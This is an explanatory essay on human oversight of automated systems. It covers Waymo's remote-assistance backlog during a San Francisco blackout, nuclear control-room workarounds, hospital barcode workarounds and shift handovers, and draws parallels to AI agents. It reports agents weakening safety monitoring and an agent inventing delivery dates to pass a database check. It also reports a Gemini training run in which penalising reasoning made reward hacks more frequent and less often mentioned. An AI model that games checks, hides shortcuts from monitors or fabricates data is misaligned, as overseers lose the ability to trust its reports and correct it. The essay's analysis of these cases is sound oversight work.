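The average wait, which looks tolerable even with 11 agents, is calculated as if the agents run into trouble independently, but exceptions often have a common cause. If a shared password expires or a supplier changes the format of its files, every agent that depends on it may stop within minutes. The person answering them may also need more than 3 minutes for each, because the situation is new to that person too.

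### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco tested this kind of escalation on 20 December 2025. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of the city. Traffic lights went out across a large area where Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers.

The cars' rule is to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they may occasionally request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but the outage also caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended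 the service and had the cars pull over.

The trouble took hours to develop. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars had handled the early stages of the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reports that more cars requested checks as they reached more dark intersections in the evening, which increasingly overloaded remote assistance.

People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)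 reports that Waymo had told the state regulator in January that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", which may be accurate but doesn't show how serious those instances were.

Waymo has not said how many people were answering requests that evening. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. By the fan-out formula, if a request takes 30 seconds, they could handle at most one request per car every 21 minutes. At that rate, 70 people could have answered one request for each of the 7,000 dark signals in 50 minutes. The backlog therefore probably arose because too many requests came at once, each took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer people were available, rather than because of the total number of signals.

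Stopping also failed to put the cars in a safe state. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office and based on letters to seven companies, explains that cars often aim for a "minimal risk condition" if they cannot reach an assistant in time, typically by pulling over. But many of Waymo's cars had stopped in traffic lanes or at intersections. A car stopped there may pose little danger to its passengers but still block fire crews on their way to a fire.

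Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, concluded from the outage that regulators should govern how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo responded mainly by reducing its cars' need for that assistance. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain says that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals do not need to request help.

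This works well when many requests have the same cause. In the example with 11 agents, one three-minute answer could release all of them, and none would wait half an hour. But a mistaken instruction to the fleet could endanger people at every dark intersection in the city, rather than only those near one car.

### When an agent should ask

There is a strong case that capable agents should handle most exceptions without a person. Waymo's cars passed thousands of dark traffic signals, and needless requests for human help caused much of the trouble. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that the company told Senator Markey its driving software resolves most of its requests before a person responds. If experts had to answer every question an agent could resolve alone, they would have little attention left for the difficult ones.

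A person may also give a worse answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that asked a remote assistant for help, received incorrect information, and then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All the companies had assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car's software did not catch this mistake.

An agent then needs to recognise the exceptions it should not resolve alone. A simple rule is to ask a person when *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent's own answer is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of asking. This assumes that the person knows the answer. Suppose the retailer has 200 orders with blank dates and would lose $50 on each wrongly scheduled delivery, or $10,000 if all of them are wrong. If a call to the warehouse costs $25 in delay and staff time,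 the agent should ask even if it is 99% sure. If asking means postponing the whole migration until morning at a cost of $2,000, it should ask only when the chance of error exceeds 20%.

Asking for confirmation also causes longer delays when many other agents are asking at the same time. A Waymo car that paused for confirmation might hold up traffic for a few seconds on an ordinary day, but during the power cut it could block a street for much longer, so the threshold for asking should have been higher. Waymo has acknowledged that it needs to adapt the checks to its current fleet size.

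Such a calculation does not help an agent that fails to notice the exception. The retailer's agent, for example, would put *p* close to zero. The browser agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study had a clearer warning, because it couldn't find a child's ticket price, but it guessed the price anyway.

The available evidence doesn't show how common such cases are. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help. A count of requests would be of limited use anyway, because it would include needless questions and omit cases where an agent should have asked but didn't. The count also depends on product settings. Claude Code's auto mode discourages clarifying questions, so a fall in their number might reflect better judgement or just stronger discouragement.

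Developers could learn more from a test like the one Roth and colleagues gave their crews. They could put known exceptions into realistic tasks, some harmless and some that require knowledge the agent does not have, and record which it resolves and which it raises. The retailer could do this easily on its test copy with a few orders whose blank dates mean different things. If the agent filled in all of them without comment, somebody else would need to look for exceptions before the migration runs.

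## Working around rules and safeguards that do not fit

A clear procedure may still not suit the plant's current state, and a safeguard may block something the crew needs to do. Operators can then comply and accept the delay, ask someone to change the rule, or work around it. A workaround is a deliberate departure from the prescribed method to achieve that method's intended goal.

### What counts as a workaround

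In an early definition from 1986, Les Gasser, who studied how people fit computers into routine work, described working around as deliberately using a computer in ways its designers had not intended, or avoiding it and doing the work by other means. *A chronology of definitions* lists this as one of three responses to what Gasser called resource slip, where a task lacks something it needs, such as time or suitable equipment. People could also fit the work and the computer to each other, or augment the computer with extra work of their own.

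Koopman and Hoffman (2003), in *Work-arounds, make-work, and kludges*, defined the term more generally as using what one knows to find another path to a goal when something blocks the first. Neither definition specifies whose goal it is. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, compares 12 earlier definitions with his own, which deliberately includes personal goals and even fraud. The narrower meaning is more useful for control rooms, where it matters whether the crew was serving the plant or itself.

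An operator who reaches for one switch and turns the one beside it has made a slip, because he did not mean to depart from the procedure. One who skips a check to go home early has committed a violation for convenience, and one who damages a pump on purpose has committed sabotage. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), called violations routine when they had become habits, typically because they saved effort and nobody enforced the rule. A workaround is defined by its purpose rather than its frequency, so a routine violation may also be a workaround.

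Motives are often mixed, and a rule's purpose may be hard to establish. Carvalho and colleagues cite the safety researcher van der Schaaf, who argued that organisations often write rules only to protect management from legal action. An operator who breaks such a rule may defeat its purpose without making the plant less safe.

### The blocked cooling circuit

The clearest example comes from the night of the instrument tests at the Brazilian plant. By early morning, the coolant was down to about 69 °C and three circuits were removing the remaining heat. Four large pumps were still circulating coolant through the reactor. They were now the main source of heat, so the shutdown procedure required the crew to turn two of them off.

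The pressure in the primary circuit was 33 bar when the operator stopped the pumps, a step that should have helped the reactor cool. The pressure rose to 36 bar, and the crew did not know why. An interlock that acted at 34 bar then blocked one of the three heat removal circuits.

The shift was ending, so operators from two crews discussed what to do. They could open an electrical breaker to physically bypass the interlock, or they could lower the pressure by spraying water into the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates pressure in the primary circuit. The water condenses some of the steam inside, so the pressure falls.

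The arriving reactor operator remembered that the crew had lowered the pressure last time, and said he knew a trick for doing it by hand. His supervisor was unsure. The departing reactor operator complained that the reactor was no longer cooling down. Judging by the transcript, the crews came close to opening the breaker. The departing operator told someone to have it opened, but the arriving foreman called out to wait because the pressure was still too high. The departing foreman then suggested the spray to the arriving supervisor, who agreed. They switched the spray to manual control and lowered the pressure by about two bar, and the blocked circuit started again. The reactor reached its cold state about an hour later.

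### Why the breaker and the spray differ

Either method would probably have restarted the circuit. But heat removal systems normally work at low pressure, and the interlock presumably protected this one from pressure it could not withstand. With the breaker open, the circuit would have run at 36 bar, and the interlock would not have stopped it if the pressure had risen to 40 or 50. The crew's spray brought the pressure back within the limit, and the interlock could still act if the pressure rose again.

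The moral difference arises because the crew could not explain the rise in pressure and had no way to establish whether the 34-bar limit mattered at that point in the shutdown. Opening the breaker would have risked the equipment, and possibly other people, on a guess that it did not. They may well have thought the limit pointless when they used the spray, but being wrong about that would not have put anything at risk.

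The departing foreman joked about cheating "the big brother", meaning the automation, but the pressure really fell, so the reading was accurate. Cheating would have meant adjusting a gauge to read 33 bar while the real pressure stayed at 36. The spray carried some risk because the crew took the pressure out of automatic control, but a drop of two bar could not have made water at 69 °C boil.

Carvalho and colleagues classify these workarounds inconsistently. When they list the two options, they call only the breaker option a violation. They later count what the crew did as a violation in Reason's sense, then conclude that nobody should interpret such adaptations as violations. Their first classification is the most useful because it separates meeting a safeguard's condition from disabling the safeguard.

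### Holding the key

Another crew at the plant had to follow a rule that did not fit their equipment. The procedure for a test before start-up required a key on the control desk to stay locked in one position, but the key turned back whenever the operator let go. The crew turned it repeatedly, looking for a position where it would lock. The supervisor finally concluded that the key had no locking mechanism and that somebody would have to hold it in place for the whole test, which took about 30 minutes.

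In Gasser's terms, the operator augmented the equipment by manually doing the job of a lock that the procedure's author thought it had. Few workarounds are more harmless, but this one still occupied one of the few operators for half an hour.

The designers may also have made the key return on purpose, so nobody could leave it in the test position and forget it. If so, a crew that taped it in place would have disabled a safeguard to satisfy the written procedure. By holding the key, the operator satisfied the procedure and kept the safeguard, though he probably wasn't thinking of this.

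### Why the designers never heard

When the circuit was blocked, the 34-bar limit might have been too tight, the pressure transmitters might have been inaccurate, or the plant might not have needed the interlock at that moment. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the plant's supplier, its engineering department and the regulator, rather than the operators, had to settle these questions. In effect, the operators were expected, without being told, to cope as best they could. They passed on what they had learned when the same problem came up again, but the researchers saw no sign that this knowledge reached the rest of the organisation.

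Success also hid the problem. Carvalho and colleagues cite the management researcher Armand Hatchuel, who observed that when operators finish a job in the time allowed, the people who wrote the procedure take this as proof that its content and timing were correct. They do not see how much the operators had to juggle.

The plant therefore depended on having someone in the room who knew about the spray. A crew without that knowledge might have opened the breaker at the end of a long night, with a reactor that had stopped cooling.

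### Passing a check without meeting its purpose

The interlock responded to the pressure itself, so to get around it the crew had to change the pressure, tamper with the measurement or disconnect the device. Many other safeguards check only a proxy for what matters, and people can satisfy them without such drastic steps.

In hospitals, for example, nurses may have to scan the barcodes on a medicine and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. A computer compares both with the prescription and warns of any mismatch. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied such systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of computer records. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

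Some nurses attached copies of a patient's barcode to a doorframe, a computer cart or the scanner itself. Others carried several patients' codes on a belt ring or wore them on a sleeve. Scanning a copy shows that the nurse has the patient's code, but not that the patient is there. When a dose required several tablets, some nurses scanned one package repeatedly, although another package might have held a different strength or a different drug. Where the computer cart was too big for a patient's room, nurses left it in the corridor and took only the scanner inside, so they could not see warnings on its screen.

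Nurses could also override the system openly by recording a reason. In the month of records from four hospitals, they did this for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. For nearly 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 medicine overrides, they recorded a scanning failure without explaining further, and for about 5,000 they recorded a missing or damaged barcode. For fewer than 40, they recorded that scanning was slower, harder or seemed unnecessary. Nurses who know their employer can read the reason may prefer to blame the barcode, so they probably overrode the system for convenience more often than they recorded. But the equipment was plainly unreliable too. Batteries failed, wireless connections dropped, and patients chewed and soaked their wristbands.

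Overrides are visible, but a scan of a copied wristband looks just like a proper scan at the bedside, so the two percentages leave out some of the most worrying workarounds. They also don't measure how many patients were harmed. Koppel and colleagues identified the errors each workaround could cause, such as giving a medicine to the wrong patient, by examining the steps that nurses changed or skipped. A more recent review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still finds that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work can easily undermine the technology's benefits.

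Alter describes nursing home staff who defeated a safeguard more directly. A computer system blocked orders for excessive doses, so staff entered several smaller doses of the same medicine that added up to the full amount, instead of discussing the dose with the pharmacist or doctor. The doctor may have had a good reason for ordering so much, but the block was useful only if it led someone to ask about the dose.

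He also describes insurance call centres where staff typed in dummy data because they had to fill in every field before they could quote a price. The furniture retailer's agent did much the same when it filled blank delivery dates with the date of the migration. This caused problems for the people who later relied on the data. Wolf and Beverungen, of Paderborn University, point out that researchers had paid little attention to how one employee's workaround changes the work of others.

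The following table compares these cases by whether people met the purpose of the safeguard or rule.

| Case | What the safeguard or rule required | How people or the agent dealt with it | Whether this met the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling circuit: spray | Pressure within 34 bar | Lowered the pressure | Yes |
| Cooling circuit: breaker | Pressure within 34 bar | Would have bypassed the interlock | No, unless the limit was unnecessary |
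| Test key | Key locked in position | Held it by hand | Yes, but it occupied an operator |
| Patient's wristband | A scan of the patient's barcode | Scanned a copy elsewhere | Only if the nurse had the right patient anyway |
| Excessive dose | No single order above the limit | Entered several smaller orders | No |
| Delivery date | A date in every row | Filled in the date of the migration | No |

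### Following every rule

Employees can also defeat the purpose of a rule by obeying it. In a work-to-rule strike, they follow management's written instructions to the letter, and production slows or stops. Management usually wants them to go back to working normally as soon as possible.

Such strikes are good evidence that ordinary production relies on people being willing to adapt or ignore some of the rules. They are weaker evidence that safety relies on this too, because a factory that runs slowly may be safe. Strikers also want to cause delay, and can pick the most obstructive reading of each rule and stop using their judgement about which rules matter. A work-to-rule strike therefore doesn't show what would happen if people followed the rules in good faith.

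### The Texas City refinery

Habitual departures from procedure can also contribute to a disaster. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180 while operators were starting up one of its units. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion. The start-up procedure required operators to fill the bottom of a tall distillation tower with liquid to a set level. They habitually filled it higher, because too low a level could upset the unit and damage the furnace that heated the liquid.

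The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower, so once the liquid rose past that range, the operators could not tell how full the tower was. On the day of the accident, they fed liquid in for hours with the outlet closed. One high-level alarm sounded early on, but a second failed, and the gauge wrongly showed the level falling. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid escaped through the relief system and ignited.

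The operators' habit fits the definition of a workaround, since they departed from the procedure to protect equipment during a start-up. Most start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high levels, and the company had not investigated them as near misses. Each one gave the operators another reason to think the habit was safe, although it showed only that the tower had not overfilled that time. The investigators also blamed faulty instruments, outdated procedures, fatigue and cost cutting, so the habit was not the sole cause.

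This differs from the spray mainly in what the operators could still see and what protection they had left. The Brazilian crew could watch the pressure, and the interlock would have acted again if they had misjudged it. At Texas City, the usual departure from procedure took the liquid beyond the range of the gauge, and no automatic device stopped the feed. Operators considering a workaround could reasonably ask whether they would discover a mistake in time.

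### When an agent departs from its instructions

AI agents also run into rules that do not fit. OpenAI's Codex requires an agent whose action has been refused to find a safer approach or ask. This is like allowing the crew to use the spray but not the breaker, although a person or a system still has to judge which of the two the agent's new approach resembles. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

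An operator's workaround has some protections that an agent's may lack. One is that a known person made the decision. The plant's managers could ask the supervisor why he agreed to the spray, retrain him or take him off the job. An agent usually leaves a much better record than a control-room crew, but somebody else has to answer for what it did. At the retailer, that person would be the developer, who may not know that the agent decided anything about blank dates.

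Operators also have colleagues who can object, as the arriving foreman did when someone was about to open the breaker. A software monitor may do this better than people, because a colleague's seniority never stops it from flagging a problem. But it can flag only what it receives, which at the retailer would not include the faulty edit.

Exposure to the consequences probably makes operators more careful, whereas an AI agent loses nothing if the lorries go to the wrong houses. But this protection is easy to overrate, because the person who works around a safeguard may not be the one who gets hurt. When a nurse scans a barcode on a doorframe, it is the patient who may take the wrong medicine. The people who died at Texas City were contractors in and around temporary offices near the unit, not the operators who had filled the tower.

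A shared purpose matters more. The Brazilian crew wanted a cold reactor and undamaged equipment, and the interlock's designers presumably wanted the same. An agent's training may have rewarded it for passing tests or finishing tasks, which usually, but not always, matches what the user wants. Even an agent with the right goal may not know what a rule is for, as in the case of the retailer's blank dates.

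A sentence explaining the rule, which the Brazilian pump test lacked, should help an agent that has the right goal but lacks the background. If the instructions explained that the warehouse uses the delivery date to schedule lorries, the agent would be more likely to realise that it should not invent one. An explanation would do less for an agent whose only goal is to pass the check, and might even show it what to leave undisturbed.

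Agents forbidden to depart from instructions at all would stall whenever an instruction was slightly wrong, much like employees who work to rule. A more practical rule would let an agent use permissions it already has to change the condition that a safeguard checks, but not let it disable the safeguard or give it false information. Under this rule, the agent could free disk space when a program will not run on a full disk, but could not edit the program to skip the check. Inventing a delivery date would also break the rule.

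### Punishing what people admit

A plant can fix a bad rule only if someone reports how people get around it. Operators who expect blame tend to keep quiet. According to Carvalho and colleagues, accident investigators are likely to hold anyone who committed a violation responsible, even if crews had done the same thing successfully many times before.

People can also avoid blame by changing what they call a mistake. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, mentions a study in which nurses got around the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. A hospital that counted reports would then have seen fewer errors even if care had not improved. None of this evidence establishes how much more people would report if they had no reason to fear punishment, because it comes mainly from what they told researchers or did while researchers watched.

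Google has measured a related effect in an AI model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. AI researchers call these shortcuts reward hacks, meaning ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

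According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts over a large number of tasks at the start of training, and that the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to how many it took later. It would have left 112 of those 1,000 unmentioned. By the end of training, it would have taken 1,260 over the same number of tasks and left about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. Anyone who looked only for suspicious words in the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting much smaller.

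The penalty on the reasoning probably caused this. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

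The model resembles silent operators only to a limited extent. An operator who hides a shortcut does so knowingly, for fear of the consequences of admitting it. The model need not have felt fear or intended to conceal anything, because training makes penalised kinds of text less likely. It may have come to take some shortcuts without reasoning about them in writing, much as people follow a habit without thinking about it.

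Operators and the model also leave different things unmentioned. Operators keep quiet about some tricks that help the plant, like the spray, so designers miss out on useful knowledge as well as warnings. The model's shortcuts defeated the purpose of its tasks, and developers would want to get rid of them even if it described every one. Operators also still tell each other what they do, so an outsider who gains their trust can find out. Developers would have to look for the model's unmentioned shortcuts in its solutions, as Google's researchers did.

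The remedies differ too. A plant has to persuade its operators that an admission will not be used against them, and one badly handled case may undo years of reassurance. A developer has to make sure that the penalty does not depend on the model's reasoning, but does not have to win the model's trust. Both can still act against a harmful shortcut when the evidence comes from somewhere other than the admission or the reasoning.

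### Turning workarounds into better rules

A reporting channel is useful if reports of workarounds reach someone who can change the rule. For the blocked circuit, two sentences could have been enough to report that the pressure rose by three bar when the crew stopped two pumps, and that this tripped the interlock at 34 bar.

An engineer might then have changed the shutdown procedure so that the crew lowered the pressure to 30 bar before stopping the pumps. The same rise would take it only to 33 bar, and the circuit would keep running. The engineer would first have to confirm that the pumps could run safely at 30 bar, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to a tired crew. Checking the transmitters might also have shown that the pressure never rose that high. In either case, the next crew would not have needed the trick.

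American nuclear plants have kept lists of "operator workarounds", which are equipment defects that operators have to compensate for. The regulator's inspectors have examined whether the listed defects together would give a crew too much to do in an emergency. The test key would probably have belonged on such a list. It was a nuisance on its own, but a dozen similar defects could occupy the whole crew.

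Protection for people who report is harder to design. In American aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for a violation that someone reports promptly, but only if it was inadvertent. Workarounds are deliberate, so a similar scheme at a plant would give operators confidentiality but no promise of leniency if managers found out some other way.

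A plant could go further and promise not to punish anyone for reporting a workaround that left the safeguard working, such as the spray or the hand-held key. It could also protect anyone who reported bypassing an interlock, but it would have to stop the practice at once and find out why the crew had thought it necessary. The promise would not need to cover sabotage or knowingly putting others in serious danger. Operators would also want to know what happened to their reports, because few people will keep filling in forms if the rules never change.

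Some workarounds can be found in records even if no one reports them. At Texas City, instrument records from earlier start-ups contained the abnormal levels. AI agents leave even better records, and overseers could search them for cases where an agent was blocked, tried another way and succeeded. Such cases may reveal a badly written rule, a clever and harmless solution, or an evasion.

This might have worked for the retailer. If the agent had first tried to copy the blank dates unchanged, the new database would have rejected them, and the trace would show the error followed by the line that filled in the migration date. Someone from the warehouse could have read that part in about a minute.

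## Watching colleagues' work and handing over a shift

When the departing operator at the Brazilian plant told someone to open the breaker, the arriving foreman overheard and called out to wait. No procedure required the foreman to listen. Crews often catch mistakes this way because people who share a room keep track of one another's work while doing their own, a practice usually called mutual monitoring. It allows a crew to know more than any one member does, as long as what one person knows reaches whoever needs it. At a change of shift, the people who know what happened go home, and the next crew has to rely on what they said and wrote down.

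### Overhearing and glancing

*Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* (Heath and Luff, 1991) studies control rooms on the London Underground. In the Bakerloo line control room, a controller manages the gaps between trains, and an information assistant at the same desk makes announcements to passengers. According to a summary on AcaWiki, the two overhear each other's phone calls and infer what they need to do next, often without speaking to each other. When the controller reworks the timetable after a disruption, he mutters the numbers, which lets the assistant follow his reasoning.

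They also correct each other discreetly. In one episode, the controller was on the phone and had not noticed a crisis on the line. To get his attention, the assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between a monitor and the line diagram, a shared display of where the trains are. This warned the controller without telling him how to do his job. Heath and Luff thought that giving each person a separate display would weaken such signals. When someone looks at a private screen, colleagues can tell that something is on it, but they can't follow the glance to see what it is, as they can with a shared diagram.

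Navigation teams on large naval ships work in a similar way. Near a port, observers sight landmarks through a telescope and report each bearing as three digits. A plotter draws the bearings as lines on a chart. Two lines are enough to fix the ship's position, but the team always uses three, which form a small triangle where they cross. A wrong bearing makes the triangle bigger. If the landmark is two nautical miles away, a one-degree error puts the line about 65 metres from the ship's true position.

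Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, studied such teams at sea and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams caught and corrected nearly all the errors themselves, so the finished positions did not reveal how often they occurred. To catch an error, a colleague had to be able to see or hear it, know enough to recognise it, and be paying attention. A different perspective also helped. An observer can treat a bearing as three digits to read out, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction and so is more likely to notice when it points the wrong way.

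Navigators usually start with the simplest jobs and move up, so the plotter has probably been a bearing observer and knows the mistakes observers make. In one case, a novice had to work out at noon how far west the ship could go and still return to harbour by 16:00. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour, and a more experienced colleague who was watching saw at once that this was wrong. If the ship was already an hour out, for example, it would have reached his mark at 15:00 and got home at 19:00. The correct method was to subtract the hour needed to get back from the four available, then sail west for half of the remaining three, turning round at 13:30.

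### Formal checks

In a formal double-check, a second person verifies a particular step because a rule requires it. This is more reliable than mutual monitoring in some respects, because it should happen however busy the crew is and usually leaves a record. But it covers only the steps that somebody thought to list. Mutual monitoring can catch mistakes outside those steps, though it can also lapse without anyone noticing. Seifert and Hutchins point out that the stress of a heavy workload may both cause more errors and leave people with less attention for noticing each other's.

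Some ships therefore assign a qualified navigator as an evaluator, who watches the team and does none of the calculations. The role is formal, but the evaluator can look for anything that seems wrong. A captain could have this person help with the calculations instead, which might reduce errors, but the team would catch fewer of the ones it made.

Informal help also depends on people knowing one another's jobs. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of work by Hutchins, attributes the robustness of navigation teams to a large overlap in what their members know. It also says that the real division of labour was very different from the nominal one. An organisation that cut the overlap to save on training would probably see no change until somebody made a mistake.

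### The foreman and the telephone

The Brazilian foreman was supposed to read the shutdown procedure aloud from his desk, but he visited the two operators' workstations nearly 40 times in two hours. Carvalho and colleagues explain that when something disrupts the routine, the foreman stops reading and walks over to be near the operators and see the instruments. They did not count how many visits caught a mistake, so the total indicates how closely he followed the work but not how much his visits helped.

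People in the same room can also judge when to interrupt. The foreman once asked the reactor operator for information while the operator was reading values from another panel. The operator finished his readings, went back to his procedure, turned to the right page and then answered. He could probably tell from the foreman's voice and posture that the question could wait.

The reactor operator received 30 calls during the shutdown, one every four minutes on average. Most were about the plant's status or unrelated to operation, and only about three concerned something he needed. He couldn't tell from the ring which calls those were. People used the control room as a call centre because they knew somebody would always be there. One operator said he sometimes answered his phone at home by saying "Control Room".

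Besides taking time, the calls interrupt other work. An operator who stops halfway through a checklist may resume at the wrong line, so he has to mark his place and check it afterwards. Carvalho and colleagues recommend distributing basic information about the reactor's status around the plant. If that ended the status calls and somebody else took the unrelated ones, the operator would have had about three calls in two hours. He would still have needed the phone, because some calls carry useful information. Another crew at the plant learned of the leaking tank and got the technician's explanation of the oscillating value by phone.

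### The boiler that was ready

On the evening of those calls, a scaffold led the panel operator to distrust a boiler that was ready for use. The plant needs a boiler to supply steam after the reactor trips, but uses it so rarely that the previous shift services and tests it beforehand. The trouble began at the handover, when the departing foreman said that boiler 1 was having its probe changed. The secondary-circuit operator asked whether this was finished. The foreman said that it was done, then that it was being tested. The operator repeated this and began a sentence about when the person testing it would be done. The new crew would need the boiler in about three hours and still did not know whether they could use it.

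Two hours later, the panel operator asked whether boiler 1 was finished. The secondary-circuit operator said yes, and the foreman added that it was "theoretically" available. The secondary-circuit operator then asked whether it was still hot. Carvalho and colleagues interpret this question as committing the panel operator to heat the boiler, and he said he would start warming it up. But a moment later he announced that he would start boiler 2, the untested spare.

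Boiler 2 failed to start. The supervisor swore and sent the panel operator to find out why. The operator came back half an hour later and reported that workers had put up a scaffold by boiler 1 to support some pipes. The supervisor asked why that should keep boiler 2 from starting. The operator admitted that there was no reason, and the supervisor told the crew to start it.

The paperwork was complete, but the panel operator's doubt was reasonable because a scaffold often means unfinished work, and the word "theoretically" would hardly have reassured him. But he seems to have acted on his doubt without telling the others about it. If someone had asked why he wanted boiler 2, he would probably have mentioned the scaffold, and a call to the field operators could have resolved his doubt before he relied on an untested boiler.

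Informal talk therefore helped cause this mistake. The handover passed on the foreman's uncertainty without the facts that could have resolved it, and the conversation two hours later did much the same. Better written records might have helped, but the researchers note that the crews were still filling in some of the documents at the time. If a job is still under way when a shift ends, the departing crew would do better to say what remains to be done and who can confirm it is finished.

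### A quieter control room

New equipment can remove people's reasons to talk to each other. For the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002), researchers observed and interviewed five crews from the Swiss nuclear plant Beznau in a training simulator. The plant was adding computerised emergency procedures and a new alarm system to a conventional control room where operators already used some computer displays.

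With paper procedures, the shift supervisor reads each step and asks the operators at the control board for the readings. The computer now gave the supervisor the readings directly and indicated whether the plant met each condition. This freed the board operators to watch the alarms, and after a reactor trip they could, without first asking the supervisor, start safety equipment that had failed to come on. Supervisors said they worked faster and felt more in control. Most board operators thought they understood the plant better, and one crew's operators said they coordinated better with each other. A couple of operators found it harder to follow what the supervisor was doing.

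In one exercise, a steam pipe broke. The board operators saw the alarm and closed the valves that isolated the break. By the time the supervisor's procedure reached the step that checked for this fault, the readings were normal again. Nobody told the supervisor about the break, and he didn't learn of it during the exercise. The shift engineer, who had been out of the room when the pipe broke, worked out what had happened from the alarm history and the control board.

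The computer also gave unsuitable guidance in three of the exercises the researchers observed, and each time the crew overrode it. In one, its guidance was to cool the reactor faster because the temperature had fallen by no more than the permitted 55 degrees over the past hour. The board operators saw from a graph that the current rate was above 60 degrees an hour, and they persuaded the supervisor not to increase it. An hourly average can mislead because it lags behind the current rate. If a temperature holds steady for half an hour and then falls at 80 degrees an hour for another half hour, the average is 40. After 15 more minutes at the same rate, the average is 60, which is over the limit.

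In another exercise, a failed sensor led the computer to direct the crew to a procedure they did not need. The supervisor may have entered it without realising, because its button had replaced the one for the next step. The shift engineer knew all along that the alarm was false, but did not know they had changed procedures until the fourth step called for adding boron to the reactor.

In two of the three cases, someone other than the supervisor detected the problem. They had different information in front of them and knew what the procedure was meant to achieve. But the instructor said that other crews had followed the same advice to cool the reactor faster, so having several people in the room did not guarantee that someone would detect the problem.

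Talking had become a separate task. One supervisor said he needed discipline to remember that the others could not see his screen, and another sometimes had to repeat an order before the board operators noticed. Some supervisors read out the main steps, while others announced only the important ones. One crew preferred their supervisor to explain in his own words what was wrong and what they were trying to achieve. Several crews said communication had been poor at the start of the week but no longer a problem by the fourth day.

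The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study shows that the old procedures kept the crew informed as a side effect of a tedious job, and that when a computer takes over that job, someone has to deliberately find another way to keep the crew informed. The study does not show whether crews do better or worse with computerised procedures, because the researchers did not measure performance and saw the crews only in fairly simple accidents, during their first week of simulator training with the new equipment.

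### What the next agent inherits

A developer who runs several AI agents may be the only one who knows what all of them are doing. Agents often work in separate sessions, and each sees only what its software or another agent gives it. Suppose the furniture retailer has one agent migrate the orders and another write the program that schedules the lorries. The scheduling agent would find a date in every row and have no reason to doubt them. In a shared office, a programmer who overheard a colleague complaining about blank dates might have asked what the blanks meant.

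Software could solve part of this problem better than an office does. A monitor can read the traces of ten agents at once, wherever they are running, without waiting for one of them to say something. It is harder to recognise that something in one trace matters to another agent's work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of several multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. These include losing earlier parts of a conversation, ignoring another agent's input, and withholding information that another agent needs. In one example, a supervising agent told a second agent to log in with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and did not tell the supervising agent.

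That resembles the steam pipe that the Swiss supervisor never heard about, although in that case the board operators had fixed the fault. The study's agents ran on models that are now old, so current agents may well make such mistakes less often. But a better model cannot use information that the handover leaves out.

An agent's handover note should therefore include its assumptions and doubts as well as what it has finished. "I filled the blank delivery dates with today's date" would have been enough for the retailer. The next agent can also go back to the full trace, whereas a new crew can't replay the previous eight hours. But a note that reports only that every row was copied and every test passed gives the agent no reason to look.

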